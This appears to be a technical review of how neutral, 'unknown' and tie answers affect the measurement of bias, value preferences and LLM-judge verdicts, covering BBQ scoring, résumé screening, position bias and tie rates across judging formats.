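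If neither original label is correct, selective accuracy is meaningless, and abstaining can't replace a right answer. An evaluator can only look at the committed answers, where the model picks one of the two original labels. Suppose a model choosing between a man and a woman answers "unknown" 90% of the time and picks the woman the other 10%. It would seem careful if judged only by its abstention rate, but completely biased if judged only by its committed answers. Several of the disagreements in this research come from reporting only one of these figures.

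### The "unknown" answer in BBQ

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses 325 templates to produce 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social stereotypes. In one template, a girl and a boy stay after a math class to talk to the teacher, and the question is "Who is bad at math?" The correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was scared of failing, which makes "the girl" correct. Each version also comes with the opposite question, "Who is good at math?", so that a model that tends to answer "the girl" regardless of the question isn't mistaken for one that follows the stereotype. The "unknown" option has ten wordings, such as "cannot be determined", so that the results don't depend on a single wording.

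"Unknown" is the neutral option here, and people find it easy to use. Individual crowdworkers chose the correct answer for 95.7% of a sample of 300 questions, and their majority vote was correct for 99.7%. The models of the time answered at most 67.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly, and between 56% and 77% of their errors on those questions matched the stereotype.

To measure bias, Parrish and colleagues first calculate the skew of the committed answers:

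s = 2 × (stereotyped answers ÷ committed answers) − 1.

For ambiguous questions, they multiply s by (1 − accuracy). Since "unknown" is always correct there, 1 − accuracy is the coverage, and the product is the skew over all ambiguous questions. *BharatBBQ* (2025), a version for Indian society, calculates the same quantity directly by subtracting the number of counter-stereotyped answers from the number of stereotyped ones and dividing by the number of ambiguous questions.

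One template describes a visit to the rooms of two students, one obese and one not. Asked whose room was sloppy, a model named the obese student 80.1% of the time and otherwise answered "unknown". Asked whose room was neat, it named the other student 88.9% of the time and otherwise answered "unknown". It never contradicted the stereotype, so the skew s is 100%. Its average rate of "unknown" answers was 15.5%, which makes its overall score 84.5%. If it had answered "unknown" 95% of the time and otherwise followed the stereotype, s would still be 100% but the overall score would be 5%.

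A low overall score can thus come from balanced answers, from few answers, or from opposite biases that cancel out across templates. Parrish and colleagues warn against treating a score near zero as proof that a model is unbiased.

### Neutral answers and the parity gap

*To Compare, or Not to Compare* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2026) rewrites BBQ and several other bias tests in two formats, using contexts that never settle the answer. The isolated format asks about one person or group at a time, as in "Was the woman the secretary?" and then "Was the man the secretary?" The comparative format asks "Who was the secretary?" and initially allows only "the woman" or "the man".

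They measured bias with the parity gap. In the comparative format, this is the percentage of committed answers that favour one target minus the percentage that favour the other, averaged over both orders of the options and all contexts. On BBQ, a gap of 100 means the model always gives the stereotyped answer, and 0 means it gives both answers equally often. The figures below ignore the direction of the gap and cover the questions about gender, which the models answered after reasoning step by step.

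Gaps were generally larger in the comparative format. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, for example, had a gap of 24.2 on BBQ in that format and 1.4 in the isolated one. Marcuzzi and colleagues conclude that direct comparison reveals prejudices that isolated questions do not. But in the isolated format, a model can answer "no" about both the woman and the man, which acts as a kind of third label and counts as no gap. Part of the difference may therefore come from letting the model decline to choose.

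They then added "Prefer not to answer" to the comparative format, always as the last option. The table shows the range of neutral answers across ten models and the average gap with and without the option. The last column gives the number of models whose gap changed by at least 5 points.

| Benchmark and question | Neutral answers | Average gap, forced choice | Average gap, neutral option | Fell / rose by 5+ |
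|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet: which sentence is more unusual? | 0.4–19.6% | 59.1 | 60.1 | 0 / 1 |
| RedditBias: which sentence is more unusual? | 0.5–43.6% | 71.8 | 75.9 | 0 / 4 |
| BBQ: who was the secretary? | 80.5–99.7% | 22.8 | 11.9 | 9 / 0 |
| DiscrimEvalGen: who should get the kidney? | 38.4–98.0% | 26.2 | 19.2 | 4 / 2 |
| DecodingTrust-Toxicity: who wrote this insult? | 0.0–84.0% | 89.2 | 93.7 | 0 / 3 |

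Marcuzzi and colleagues describe the neutral option's effect as marginal and say it rarely shifts the gap by more than 5 points. That fits the StereoSet results, but overall the gap moved by at least 5 points in 23 of the 50 model-benchmark combinations. On BBQ, the gap fell by more than 5 points in nine of the ten models.

The fall on BBQ doesn't show that the non-neutral answers became fairer, because it depends partly on how the researchers handle neutral answers. They collect 25 answers to each prompt, discard the neutral ones and calculate the gap from the rest. If all 25 are neutral, they record a gap of zero. The published figure therefore measures neither the gap among non-neutral answers nor the gap across all answers.

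Suppose a model answers each of 100 prompts 25 times. For 90 of the prompts, all its answers are neutral. For each of the other 10, it gives 24 neutral answers and one stereotyped answer. All the non-neutral answers follow the stereotype, so the gap among them is 100. The published method calculates a gap for each prompt, which is 100 for ten prompts and zero for ninety, and averages these to get 10. Over all 2,500 answers, the gap is only 0.4.

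The gap over all answers can't be larger than the share of committed answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B gave neutral answers to 99.5% of BBQ questions, so its gap over all answers was at most 0.5, although its published gap was 8.2. The same limit shows that the gap over all answers fell in all ten models, including the one whose published gap rose.

On RedditBias, the two ways of counting lead to different conclusions about the same model. Qwen3-30B-A3B had a gap of 68.4 under forced choice. With the neutral option, it abstained 43.6% of the time and had a published gap of 70.8. If 70.8 is the gap among committed answers, the option left the model's leaning about the same. Over all answers, the gap would be about 40 (70.8 × 0.564) if the neutral answers were spread evenly over the prompts, and it could not exceed 56.4 however they were spread. The 70.8 figure measures skew when the model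 commits, while the 40 figure measures skew across all the answers users receive, which parallels the distinction between selective and generalized risk for errors.

The abstention rate can't replace either figure. Across 19 models, the rate on BBQ was almost unrelated to the size of the published gap (rank correlation −0.09). A model that abstains more often than another may still give more skewed answers when it does choose one.

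The differences between benchmarks also suggest that models' answers depend on what the question asks. A StereoSet item asks whether it is more unusual for a schoolboy to play football or to play with dolls at recess. A model can treat that as a factual question about how often boys do each thing, which gives it little reason to abstain. The BBQ story doesn't identify the secretary, and the models abstained most of the time. "Prefer not to answer" is also an odd label for missing information because it describes a refusal, whereas BBQ's own wordings mean that nobody can know.

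### Résumés that could tie

In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether a job applicant's ethnic background affects how models judge a résumé. They wrote 20 résumés and made 31 versions of each. The versions differed only in a final section on activities and interests, which could hint at an Anglo, First Nations, Chinese, Indian or Vietnamese background. Nine models compared each version with one that lacked the section, in both orders. In some prompts the models had to pick a winner, and in others they could declare a tie.

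When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared them in at least 94% of comparisons. When forced to choose, the models mostly picked whichever résumé came first. They also preferred résumés with the extra section, which won 64.8% of their comparisons if the section gave no hint of ethnicity and between 58.8% and 63.4%, depending on the group, if it did.

When models had to choose between an Anglo résumé and one from the other group, they selected the other group's résumés at 39% of the Anglo rate, a selection-rate ratio of 0.39. A common US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 result spurious because it disappeared when models could declare ties.

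But if every pair appears equally often in each order, a model that always picks the first résumé selects both groups at the same rate, so the ratio is 1. A ratio of 0.39 therefore means that the model responded to the content in some way or that the orders were unbalanced. If the two rates come from the same pairs, 0.39 corresponds to about 28 wins for one group against 72 for the other.

When the models scored each résumé separately from 0 to 100, the common difference between Anglo and minority applicants was under 0.13 points, which suggests that response may be small. A forced choice can turn a difference of that size into a win every time, because it records only the winner and not the margin. The ratio then measures how consistently a model favors one group, while the scores measure how strongly. However, the scores varied little between candidates, so they might have missed a real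 effect.

Near-universal ties are also hard to interpret without pairs that should not tie, because a model that declared a tie between any two résumés would pass this test perfectly. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) addressed this by building both kinds of pair. To make unequal pairs, they started with a résumé that met a job's requirements, then removed required qualifications or added preferred ones. To make equal pairs, they reworded the résumé, kept its qualifications and added different signals of race and gender. A valid screener should pick the stronger candidate in unequal pairs and abstain on equal ones.

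Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 picked the stronger candidate in 96% of the unequal pairs, but Castleman and colleagues found that models did not reliably abstain on the equal ones. This differs from Chen and Xiao's result, possibly because the rewording gave models something to prefer, or because the models and prompts differed. When models must choose a candidate, Castleman and colleagues instead check whether each group wins about half of the equal pairs. In some occupations, such as software engineering, some models favoured Black candidates and women, so the skew doesn't always follow the traditional direction of discrimination.

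### Value questions and "it depends"

Value questions often have no correct label, whereas the correct label for two equal résumés is a tie. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested whether models that say they rank one value above another also act that way in specific dilemmas. They asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, in pairs. They also gave the models 3,000 dilemmas in which each of two actions served different values. They then ranked the values separately from the stated preferences and the choices, and calculated the rank correlation between the two.

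Mahajan and colleagues either forced the models to choose or offered them two more answers, "equal" and "depends". With these options, the models gave neutral answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the stated-value questions. The researchers discarded the neutral answers and built the rankings from the rest.

For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between stated values and choices in dilemmas was about 0.2 when both sets of questions forced a choice. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer neutrally about its values but still had to choose in the dilemmas, and it also rose for most other models. When models could answer neutrally in both sets, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many of them.

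Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to the neutral options removing weak preferences from the stated ranking. On this view, forced answers about values that a model ranks equally add noise, and the remaining answers predict its behaviour better. The neutral options would then be informative in much the same way as abstentions that fall on likely errors. A more direct test would keep the forced answers and drop only the pairs on which the model later chose a neutral option. If the correlation rose by the same amount, dropping those pairs would explain the rise. Otherwise, the improvement might come from different answers to the new prompts, which ask which value should "generally" or "usually" take priority.

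The fall in the third condition is weaker evidence that models have no values to act on. The 16 values form 240 ordered pairs, and five wordings of each make 1,200 questions. The researchers excluded models that were neutral more than 99% of the time, but a model just below that limit would give only about 12 non-neutral answers from which to rank 16 values. The dilemmas have the same problem, because some small Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them, which left only a few unusual cases to base their rankings on.

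"Equal" means that two values have the same weight, while "depends" is compatible with strong preferences that change with the circumstances. A model could answer "depends" when asked about privacy and truthfulness in general and still choose confidently in every dilemma. Discarding that model's neutral answers would remove strong conditional preferences along with weak ones.

### Does forced choice expose a preference or create one?

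Marcuzzi and colleagues recommend forced comparisons as a stress test for hidden bias, whereas Chen and Xiao say their own forced comparisons produce false alarms. Both can be right, because a clear choice or an apparent balance can each result from several kinds of behaviour. The hypothetical cases below show four models choosing between options X and Y.

| Behaviour | Picks X when X is first | Picks X when X is second | Average | Score for X minus score for Y, out of 100 |
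|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0 |
| Slightly favours X | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.1 |
| Strongly favours X | 100% | 100% | 100% | 20 |

Swapping the order separates the second case from the last two, even in the average. But the first two cases both average 50%, so the evaluator can tell them apart only by looking at each order separately. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found this problem when they tested nine models on 18 value dilemmas, collecting 20 answers in each order. Their index is 0 when a model appears evenly divided on every dilemma and 1 when it always takes the same side. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.06, which looked close to neutral, but it had favoured the same answer letter in both orders on all 18 dilemmas. When it could reason before answering, it favoured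 the same letter in both orders on only 22% of them, and the index rose to 0.63.

Won and colleagues recommend reporting the share of dilemmas with the same majority letter in both orders, alongside the index. An evaluator should compare that share with the roughly 34% expected from a model choosing at random in this design. If the share is higher, a low index isn't evidence of neutrality, and the evaluator should report the model's choices on the other dilemmas separately.

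*Utility Engineering* (2025) argues instead that always picking the same letter is how models express indifference when they have no other way to do so. For example, GPT-4o picked "A" in both orders when it had to choose between $3,000 and a car. If this interpretation is right, averaging the two orders correctly records a 50–50 preference. The paper reports that averaging makes models' choices fit a consistent set of utilities much better.

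DeepSeek's change suggests that a fixed letter doesn't always mean indifference, but it doesn't show which of the two results reflects the model's real preference, since reasoning might reveal a preference or produce one. Won and colleagues don't claim that the answers given after reasoning are the true ones. Offering a tie would help test the two interpretations, because a model that uses "A" to mean "no preference" should switch to the tie on those items and still choose between options of clearly different value.

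The same problem could affect Marcuzzi and colleagues' results. They found much smaller gaps when models answered without reasoning (GPT-OSS-120B's gap on RedditBias fell from 77 to 0) and concluded that reasoning strengthens bias. But the parity gap averages the two orders, so a model that always picked "A" would also score 0. Separate results for each order would show whether the models had become even-handed or had stopped responding to the content.

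Repeated runs can distinguish a random choice from a consistent one only if the model samples its answers. Chen and Xiao used settings that make a model pick its most probable token, as did Mahajan and colleagues. With these settings, a model that gives X a 51% chance and Y 49% picks X every time, so asking again adds no information. Sampling many answers, or reading the probabilities directly, would show that X and Y were almost equally likely.

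Marcuzzi and colleagues sampled the models' answers and found that many choices the models described as random were not. They searched the models' reasoning for words such as "random", "guess", "unsure" and "either", a list that covers more than explicit claims of randomness. They then checked whether the choice stayed the same when they swapped the options, as a random choice would half the time. When asked who had written a toxic sentence, nine of the ten models kept the same choice at least 80% of the time. In a cleaner test, the researchers told the models to answer randomly. Llama 3.1 70B's gap on StereoSet fell only from 61 to 59, while GPT-OSS-120B's fell from 65 to 3. Some models can therefore suppress the skew when asked, while others can't or don't.

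Even a consistent choice may not reflect a preference that the model would otherwise report. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose for invented users, some risk-seeking and some risk-averse. They ruled out a hidden preference by stating that the user had no preference between vivid and muted colours. The user's attitude to risk should therefore not affect which colour of phone case the model picks. A similar test varied the user's attitude to time and measured choices about sound.

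Across the five models, the change shifted these unrelated choices by more than 15 percentage points in 38% to 76% of 477 test settings. When the prompt instead stated a definite preference, such as for muted colours, shifts that large occurred in at most 3.6% of settings. The models usually reported the user's neutrality correctly when asked, even where their choices shifted. Forcing a choice had made an association between risk and bright colours look like a preference, and the effect was systematic enough to persist when the order changed.

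When Ren and colleagues added a third label for indifference, either the unrelated shifts stayed large or the intended effect became much weaker. For one model, the user's attitude to risk had only 13% to 29% of its normal effect on choices about risk. That model had apparently started using the label even when the user had a preference.

Graded scores separate a slight preference from a strong one, which neither swapping nor repetition can do if the model always picks the same option. But a model's ratings and choices don't always come from the same process. When Ren and colleagues edited models' internal activations to remove the unwanted influence, the shift in seven-point ratings fell by 56% to 86%, but the shift in two-way choices fell by only 13% to 31%. Equal scores are therefore good evidence that a model rates two candidates alike, but weaker evidence that it will treat them alike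 when it has to pick one.

A model may decline to choose even when it isn't offered a neutral option, and the prompt can also suppress that response. In Won and colleagues' trials, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 declined to choose 74 out of 720 times when accessed directly, often because a single letter would misrepresent a judgment that depended on the situation. It always chose when accessed through a subscription client, so an auditor who used only the client would not see these refusals. The refusals also disappeared when the researchers added a typical set of agent instructions to the direct version.

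An evaluator can distinguish these behaviours by scoring abstention and direction separately, as Wachter and colleagues do for political statements. They first estimate how likely a model is to avoid a statement, then estimate its political leaning from the responses in which it took a side. This prevents frequent refusals from being mistaken for moderate views, though the second estimate still covers only the statements on which the model took a side.

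Which result matters most depends on how people will use the model. A choice that disappears when the model can declare a tie is weak evidence of what the model values. But if an employer's software must always pick one of two applicants, even a preference of a tenth of a point can decide who gets the interview. Allowing ties helps that employer only if a fair rule settles them. Picking the first applicant on the list would bring back the position effect, while a lottery would give both the same chance.

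## Ties declared by models that judge two answers

Developers often use one language model to judge the answers of others, because human graders are slow and expensive. The judge may read a question and two answers and reply "A", "B" or "tie". It may instead score each answer separately, in which case equal scores count as a tie even though the judge didn't declare one. Developers can use the results to rank models, choose which answer a user receives or select training examples. One of the two answers is often better than the other, which was not true of the matched résumés in the previous section, so a tie can be a mistake.

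*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) gives a common reason for offering a "no preference" option: when two answers are equally correct or equally incorrect, a forced verdict only adds noise. A tie therefore doesn't show whether either answer is any good. But *BayesJudge* (2026) proves that without the option, later analysis can't recover the number of ties from the forced verdicts alone. If A wins 60 of 100 comparisons, it may have been better in 60 and worse in 40, or better in only 20, with the other 80 being ties that the judge split evenly.

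### Position bias

Judges often favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. According to *DIAL* (2026), the strength of this position bias varies with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison. The usual remedy is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers, and to keep the verdict only if both orders give the same result.

When a judge's verdicts on a pair conflict, *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* picks a winner at random, while Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, score the comparison as 0.5, the same as a tie. A count of ties may therefore include pairs on which the judge never answered "tie".

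Gondara and colleagues also measured the bias directly. Three judges compared 500 answers with a fixed alternative in both orders, using five verdicts from "A much better" (+2) to "B much better" (−2). If q is the judge's preference for an answer and b is its preference for slot A, the verdict is

q + b when the answer is in slot A, and −q + b when it is in slot B.

The value b is half the sum of the two verdicts. It averaged −0.33 for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.5-9B, which favoured the second slot, and +0.89 for Nemotron 3 Nano, which strongly favoured the first.

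By this formula, a tie in one order can hide a preference. If q is 1 and b is −1, the first verdict is 0, a tie. After the swap, the verdict is −2, which means the answer that moved to slot B is much better.

One test for position bias puts the same answer in both slots, so any verdict other than a tie must come from position. Across 4,000 such comparisons, DeepSeek declared a tie 95.8% of the time, Qwen 99.6% and Nemotron only 42.3%. DeepSeek and Qwen nearly pass this test but still favour the second slot when the answers differ, so the test detects only the more severe cases of position bias.

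### Equal scores that hide a difference

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested two ways of judging 7,000 pairs of answers to questions from Chatbot Arena, a service where people compare chatbots. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100 without seeing the other, and also compared the two directly. Landesberg checked both methods against stored reference scores, which are an imperfect measure of quality.

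Scoring the two answers separately produced ties on 59.8% of the pairs, while comparing them directly produced ties on 3.9%. In 3,662 of the pairs that tied when scored separately, the reference favoured one answer. Direct comparison gave a verdict on 97.9% of these and was right in 78.5%. Its accuracy rose from 66.3% when the reference scores were close together to 94.1% when they were far apart.

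Guessing would have been right half the time, so GPT-5 could detect differences, some of them large, between answers with equal scores. By the break-even test from earlier sections, the ties were worth keeping only if a tie was less than about 22% as bad as a wrong verdict. If a system breaks ties with a coin toss, a tie is half as bad as a wrong verdict.

Landesberg attributes much of the problem to the coarse scores. GPT-5 used only about 20 different values, so two answers that a finer scale would put at 83 and 87 might both get 85. But a judge that sees both answers may also detect a flaw that it missed when scoring one alone. In Landesberg's pilot with 500 questions and four answers to each, averaging five scores per answer reduced the share of questions with a tie for the top score from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. The small gain in accuracy suggests that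 direct comparison does more than undo the rounding.

The prompts differed too. For direct comparison, Landesberg told GPT-5 that ties were not allowed unless the answers were "truly indistinguishable". This made the comparison more like a forced-choice follow-up, so the 3.9% doesn't measure how often GPT-5 would have called two answers equal without that instruction.

Requiring verdicts from a judge can also make its decisions worse. In a smaller test, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5 each picked the best of four answers, either by scoring each answer separately or by comparing every pair. Landesberg measured how much of the possible improvement over a random pick each method achieved. GPT-4.1-mini achieved 26.2% with scores and 12.3% with comparisons, over 100 questions. GPT-5 achieved 79.8% with scores and 68.6% with comparisons, over 40 questions. The samples are small, so the sizes of these differences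 are uncertain.

Tied scores were also a poor guide to which questions needed a second opinion. Landesberg simulated sending a quarter of the questions to a better judge. Choosing those with the smallest gap between the top two scores gave 5% of the possible gain over choosing at random, since nearly every question had a gap of zero. Landesberg also asked the judge for a range around each score, and choosing the questions with the widest ranges gave 26%.

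### How the format sets the number of ties

Gondara and colleagues had their three judges score 15,406 answers to 4,000 prompts in five formats. The table gives the range across the judges.

| Format | Chance that two random answers get equal scores | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50–58% | 77–78% |
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 24–30% | 60–66% |
| Score from 0 to 100 | 10–14% | 40–47% |
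| Comparison with one fixed answer | 26–37% | 23–67% |
| Comparison of every pair of answers | 4–7% | 4–10% |

The format explained 97% of the variation in the chance of equal scores, and the judge explained 0.4%. Much of the format's effect is arithmetic, because with only two possible scores, two random answers get the same score at least half the time. The format explained 54% of the variation in how far the chance of equal scores exceeded the minimum that each format imposes. Most of the rest depended on how a particular judge used a particular format.

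A longer scale, from 0 to 100, helped less than its length suggests. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and at least three-quarters of the scores they gave were multiples of five. The scale separated answers about as well as seven to ten equally used levels would. These results depend on the judge giving its single most probable score. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, would break many of the ties.

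Tie rates can vary more between judges than they did across Gondara and colleagues' three models. Landesberg had five judges score answers to the same 500 questions from 0 to 100. Four of them scored 55% to 61% of pairs as ties, but GPT-5.2 did so for only 24.8%.

Changing the instructions can affect the number of ties even more than changing the scale. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, asked five small open models to compare 1,000 pairs of summaries, most of them two paraphrases by the same model. With a basic prompt, the judges never declared a tie. With a prompt that named four criteria, such as accuracy and fluency, they declared between 710 and 840 ties. When they had to record evidence on each criterion before scoring, the count rose to between 824 and 937. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs marked 94 and 92 as ties, so the high counts seem reasonable.

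The 0% tie rate is harder to interpret because Tapwal and colleagues write that the basic judge "cannot abstain", but the prompt they publish lists "Tie" among the permitted verdicts. If the judges could choose it, naming four criteria was enough to raise the tie rate from 0% to over 70%. If they couldn't, the 0% rate isn't evidence of anything about the judges.

The researchers then labelled one summary as the work of a language model and the other as the work of older software. With the four-criteria prompt, ties fell to between 76 and 215. When the judges recorded evidence first, ties stayed between 825 and 925. These ties are better evidence that the judges found the summaries equal, because labels that were no evidence of quality didn't break them. But as with the tied résumés, the judges also need testing on pairs in which one answer is better.

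### Equivalent, close and unequal answers

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, built pairs of answers to questions that require facts from several documents. Both answers in each pair reach the same correct conclusion, but only one displays citations.

- In 200 equivalent pairs, the citations add no information, so a tie is correct.
- In 100 close pairs, the answer without citations is slightly more specific. At least one of two annotators chose a tie for 96 of them, so a judge's tie may be a fair expression of doubt.
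- In 100 unequal pairs, the answer with citations omits a necessary step. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91, so a tie usually means that the judge has missed or ignored a real difference.

The judges, in table order, were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. The plain prompt asks for the better answer. The "correctness first" prompt instructs the judge to ignore citation style and to use completeness to choose between equally correct answers. The strict prompt requires a tie whenever the final answers are equally correct.

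| Share of ties | Plain | Correctness first | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs | 14% / 49% / 53% | 99.5% / 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| Close pairs | 32% / 52% / 70% | 99% / 98.5% / 99% | 100% / 100% / 99.5% |
| Unequal pairs | 0% / 0% / 0.5% | 1% / 28.5% / 21% | 98% / 89% / 85% |

(The "correctness first" figures for equivalent pairs come from a separate set of 200.)

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 preferred the answer with citations in 86% of equivalent pairs, so it gave too few ties. The strict prompt removed that bias but also produced ties on most unequal pairs. The strict prompt included an instruction to disregard the missing step, so those ties don't show that the judges failed to detect it.

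The "correctness first" results are more informative because that prompt asked the judges to consider completeness. GPT-5.5 still separated almost all the unequal pairs, but Claude and DeepSeek often did not. Claude declared a tie in at least one order on 42 of the 100 unequal pairs. At least one annotator had chosen a tie for only five of those 42, and about four would be expected if Claude had chosen its ties at random. Claude declared 57 ties over both orders, so it tied in both on only about 15 pairs. Accepting a tie only when the judge declares one in both orders would have removed most of these mistakes.

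Zhao and colleagues used 50 more pairs of answers about financial reports to test which part of the prompt's wording mattered. Claude never declared a tie when given a faithful rewording of the "correctness first" prompt, but always did when given a version that required a tie whenever the final answers matched.

In another test, the three judges first listed each answer's facts, reasoning and gaps, leaving out the citations, and then compared the lists. They preferred the complete answer in 97% to 100% of comparisons on unequal pairs and still declared a tie on every equivalent pair. They could therefore recognise the difference while ignoring the citations. But the lists record missing support, so much of the judging may happen in the first step. The procedure also costs five to six times as much as a single comparison.

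### Split votes

Some systems ask a judge several times and treat an evenly split vote as a tie. Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, collected four votes on each pair of answers, using two wordings of the prompt and showing the answers in both orders with each. At temperature 0, where a model picks its most probable token, Qwen3.6-27B produced 929 two–two splits. In 905 of them, it had chosen whichever answer was shown first all four times, so each answer received two votes.

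A split caused by position can still show that a pair is close. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised Qwen's share of two–two splits from 19% to 39%. The rise averaged 37 percentage points on items where Qwen had shown little net preference at temperature 1, but less than one point where it had clearly favoured the right answer. Position seems to decide the verdict mainly when the judge otherwise has little preference. This gives some support to the view in *Utility Engineering* that always picking the same letter can express indifference.

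However, a split can also conceal a useful preference. Feng and colleagues analyse a judge that picks the right answer every time in one order and 20% of the time in the other, or 60% on average. They compare it with a judge that is right 60% of the time in either order. Over four independent votes, the results are:

| Judge | Right majority | Split | Wrong majority | Accuracy if a coin toss settles splits |
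|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depends on order | 36% | 64% | 0% | 68% |
| Same in both orders | 47.5% | 34.6% | 17.9% | 64.8% |

The judge that depends on order looks worse if splits count as failures and better if a coin toss settles them.

The same choice affected Qwen's results. When Feng and colleagues treated two–two splits as abstentions, lowering the temperature reduced Qwen's estimated accuracy by 1.9 points. When they settled the splits with a coin toss, it raised estimated accuracy by 8.0 points. Neither change was statistically reliable on its own, but the 9.8-point difference between them was. With splits as abstentions, the lower temperature reduced wrong verdicts by 12.8 points and increased abstentions by 14.7 points. By these estimates, lowering the temperature was worthwhile if an abstention was less than about 0.87 times as bad as an error.

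### What a reader can infer from a tie

A tie is evidence that two answers are equivalent only if the judge declares ties more often on equivalent pairs than on unequal ones. Suppose that half the pairs in a test are like Zhao and colleagues' equivalent pairs and half are like their unequal ones. A tie from GPT-5.5 would then mark an equivalent pair close to 100% of the time with the plain prompt, 99% with the "correctness first" prompt and 51% with the strict prompt. For Claude with the "correctness first" prompt, the figure would be 78%.

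With the plain prompt, ties are trustworthy but rare. GPT-5.5 would still give a verdict on 86% of the equivalent pairs, and these pairs would account for nearly half of all its verdicts. To interpret both ties and verdicts, an evaluator therefore needs to know how often the judge declares a tie on pairs known to be equal and on pairs with the smallest difference that matters for the task.

Equal scores support the weaker conclusion that any difference between the answers was too small for the judge to express on that scale or too subtle for it to detect in separate readings. Comparing the answers directly in both orders can test this. For a split vote, the evaluator should again look at each order separately. If the verdicts varied within an order, chance or the wording of the prompt contributed to the split.

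A reader can infer that a judge model found no important difference between two answers on the prompt's criteria if it declares a tie in both orders, an irrelevant label doesn't change that verdict, and it reliably distinguishes between answers known to be unequal. People may still disagree with the tie.

An evaluator can also state a probability that A is better instead of declaring a tie, but that probability needs checking too. Landesberg tried this on 490 pairs. When the stated probability was between 40% and 60%, A won 53% of the time, so these pairs were close to toss-ups. When it was between 60% and 80%, A won only 46% of the time, so a user who treated only the first group as ties would have accepted verdicts from the second that were no better than guesses.

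## Does the third label fall where people disagree?

A researcher can test whether a model's third label marks ambiguous items by collecting labels for each item from many people and checking whether the model uses the third label more often on items where people disagree. Like the test with tied résumés, this one also needs items for comparison, in this case items that people agree on.

The usual measure of division is entropy. If a share pᵢ of people choose label i, the entropy in bits is

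H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Entropy is 0 when everyone chooses the same label. With two labels, a 50/50 split gives the maximum of 1, a 70/30 split gives 0.88 and a 90/10 split gives 0.47. Entropy doesn't depend on which labels people chose. A 50/50 split between "yes" and "no" has the same entropy as one between "yes" and "unclear", although people chose the third label only in the second case.

The evaluator also has to check that the third label came from the model. In *FLARE*, Madhavan, Antonie and Scott (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo sort 900 texts containing election misinformation by type of manipulation. They marked a text "Inconclusive" if none of six attempts gave a valid answer in the required format. Adding examples to the prompt raised the share of "Inconclusive" texts from 1.4% to 52.9%, but 71% of those were formatting failures, such as an extra word before the label, so the texts may not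 have been ambiguous.

### Neutral answers to disputed questions

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) collected about 900 disputed questions, each with two possible answers, from ten datasets. The questions cover moral dilemmas, matters of taste, political controversies and unsolved scientific problems. Four of the datasets included human votes, and from these the researchers kept questions on which people were closely divided, usually with no more than 70% choosing either answer. For most of the other datasets, they used the kind of question or its source, such as a website that lists arguments for and against public policies, to judge whether it was disputed.

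The study covered five models current in 2024. When asked a question directly, a model could take either side or call the matter debatable. As a judge, it read a short argument for each side, written by another copy of the same model, and either scored each argument from 0 to 10 or picked the better one, with a tie allowed. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of neutral responses, averaged over the ten datasets, counting ties and equal scores as neutral.

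| Model | Answering | Scoring separately | Comparing | Judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61 | 61 | 6 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | 72 | 33 | 11 | 36 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61 | 38 | 0.3 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 | 29 | 0.4 | 62 |
| Mistral 7B | 88 | 33 | 13 | 38 |

Radharapu and colleagues conclude that models lose much of their neutrality when they act as judges. The drop is large, but part of it may come from the task. Judges were prompted to consider helpfulness, accuracy and depth, so they could prefer the better-written argument without taking a side on the question. The tie rate also depended on which model judged the debate and hardly at all on which models argued, which suggests that each judge had its own threshold for declaring a tie.

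Some ties came from the length of the answers rather than the dispute. When GPT-4o scored one-word answers such as "yes" and "no" instead of full arguments, it gave every answer in one dataset of personal disputes a 1 because it treated them all as too short to be useful. Both sides therefore tied on every question.

The neutral answers in the first column depended partly on the prompt offering that choice. GPT-4o's rate of neutral responses averaged 71% across nine of the datasets when the prompt included the option and 38% when it didn't. The rate fell from 85% to 31% on questions where websites give conflicting evidence, but only from 97% to 89% on matters of taste. Radharapu and colleagues say that models don't naturally adopt a neutral stance unless the prompt offers one. That is true of most of their datasets, but GPT-4o still gave mostly neutral answers on taste and political controversies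 without the option.

Neutral answers were least common where the evidence of human disagreement was strongest. They made up an average of about 50% of responses on the four datasets with recorded votes and 84% on the other six. The questions in one of the four are about which of two events better explains how a short story ends. People had split on these questions, yet four of the five models gave neutral answers to at most 26% of them. On the political controversies, all five gave neutral answers at least 90% of the time. The models seem to detect controversial topics better than they detect ordinary questions on which people differ.

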